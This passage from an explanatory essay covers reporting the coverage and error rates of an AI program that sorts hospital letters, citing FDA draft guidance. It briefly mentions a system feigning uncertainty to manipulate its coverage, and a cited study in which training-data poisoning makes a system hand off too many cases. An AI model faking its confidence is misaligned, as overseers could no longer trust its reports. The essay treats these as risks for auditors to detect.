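A more serious concern is that organizations will adjust their methods to improve the published figures. The hospital could test the program in an unusually easy week. It could also relabel withheld letters as "incomplete", which would remove them from the total and raise coverage. The best protection is to account for every case that arrived, including those that never reached the model. FDA asks in its draft for a similar account of every person enrolled in a study, and for a record of the software version used on each patient. It also tells manufacturers not to adjust a model based on the test results.

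These checks would miss some manipulation, such as the false uncertainty that Rabanser and colleagues describe. To find it, an auditor has to compare the system's confidence with its results.

Outsiders can also interfere with a system's coverage. Rabanser and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lorenz and colleagues in which attackers tamper with the training data so that a system hands over far more cases than it should, creating a great deal of extra work for people. A weekly coverage figure would at least make such an attack visible.

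#### Numbers that people misread

Some readers may think "60% coverage" means that the program is right 60% of the time. Others may take the 2.3% error rate as the risk for every letter, although the program's less confident answers are wrong about 5% of the time. The FDA warns that even explanations meant to help can seriously mislead users if nobody tests them. It recommends checking whether users can find and apply information that is supposed to reduce a risk.

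An operator should test a tradeoff report in the same way, and put a plain summary at the top. The hospital's could read, "Of every 1,000 letters, the program sorts 600 and gets about 14 wrong. Staff sort the other 400 and get about 20 wrong." If readers misunderstand the report, the operator should rewrite it rather than leave out the figures, since readers without figures can only guess.

The FDA points out that telling users about a significant clinical risk, such as poor performance in one group of patients, may not be enough to control it. The hospital still has to address the southern clinics' error rate after publishing it.

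#### Costs that nobody can agree on

Every threshold implies a number of right answers that one error cancels out, even if nobody chose that number. The hospital's 90% threshold implies nine. People will disagree about what the number should be, and some will refuse to give one.

Often the disagreement does not affect the decision. In the worked example, the program should sort the same 600 letters for any error penalty between 4 and 19, leaving aside the cost of review. A manager who would set the penalty at 5 and a patients' group that would set it at 15 can therefore accept the same threshold. The report should state this range along with the penalty the hospital assumed.

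If the manager's figure were 3, the two sides would want different thresholds, and the curve would show the tradeoff they disagreed about. Moving from 60% to 80% coverage would save the staff 17 hours a week, but 30 more patients a week would have their letters in the wrong queue, because the program would make 40 more errors and the staff ten fewer.
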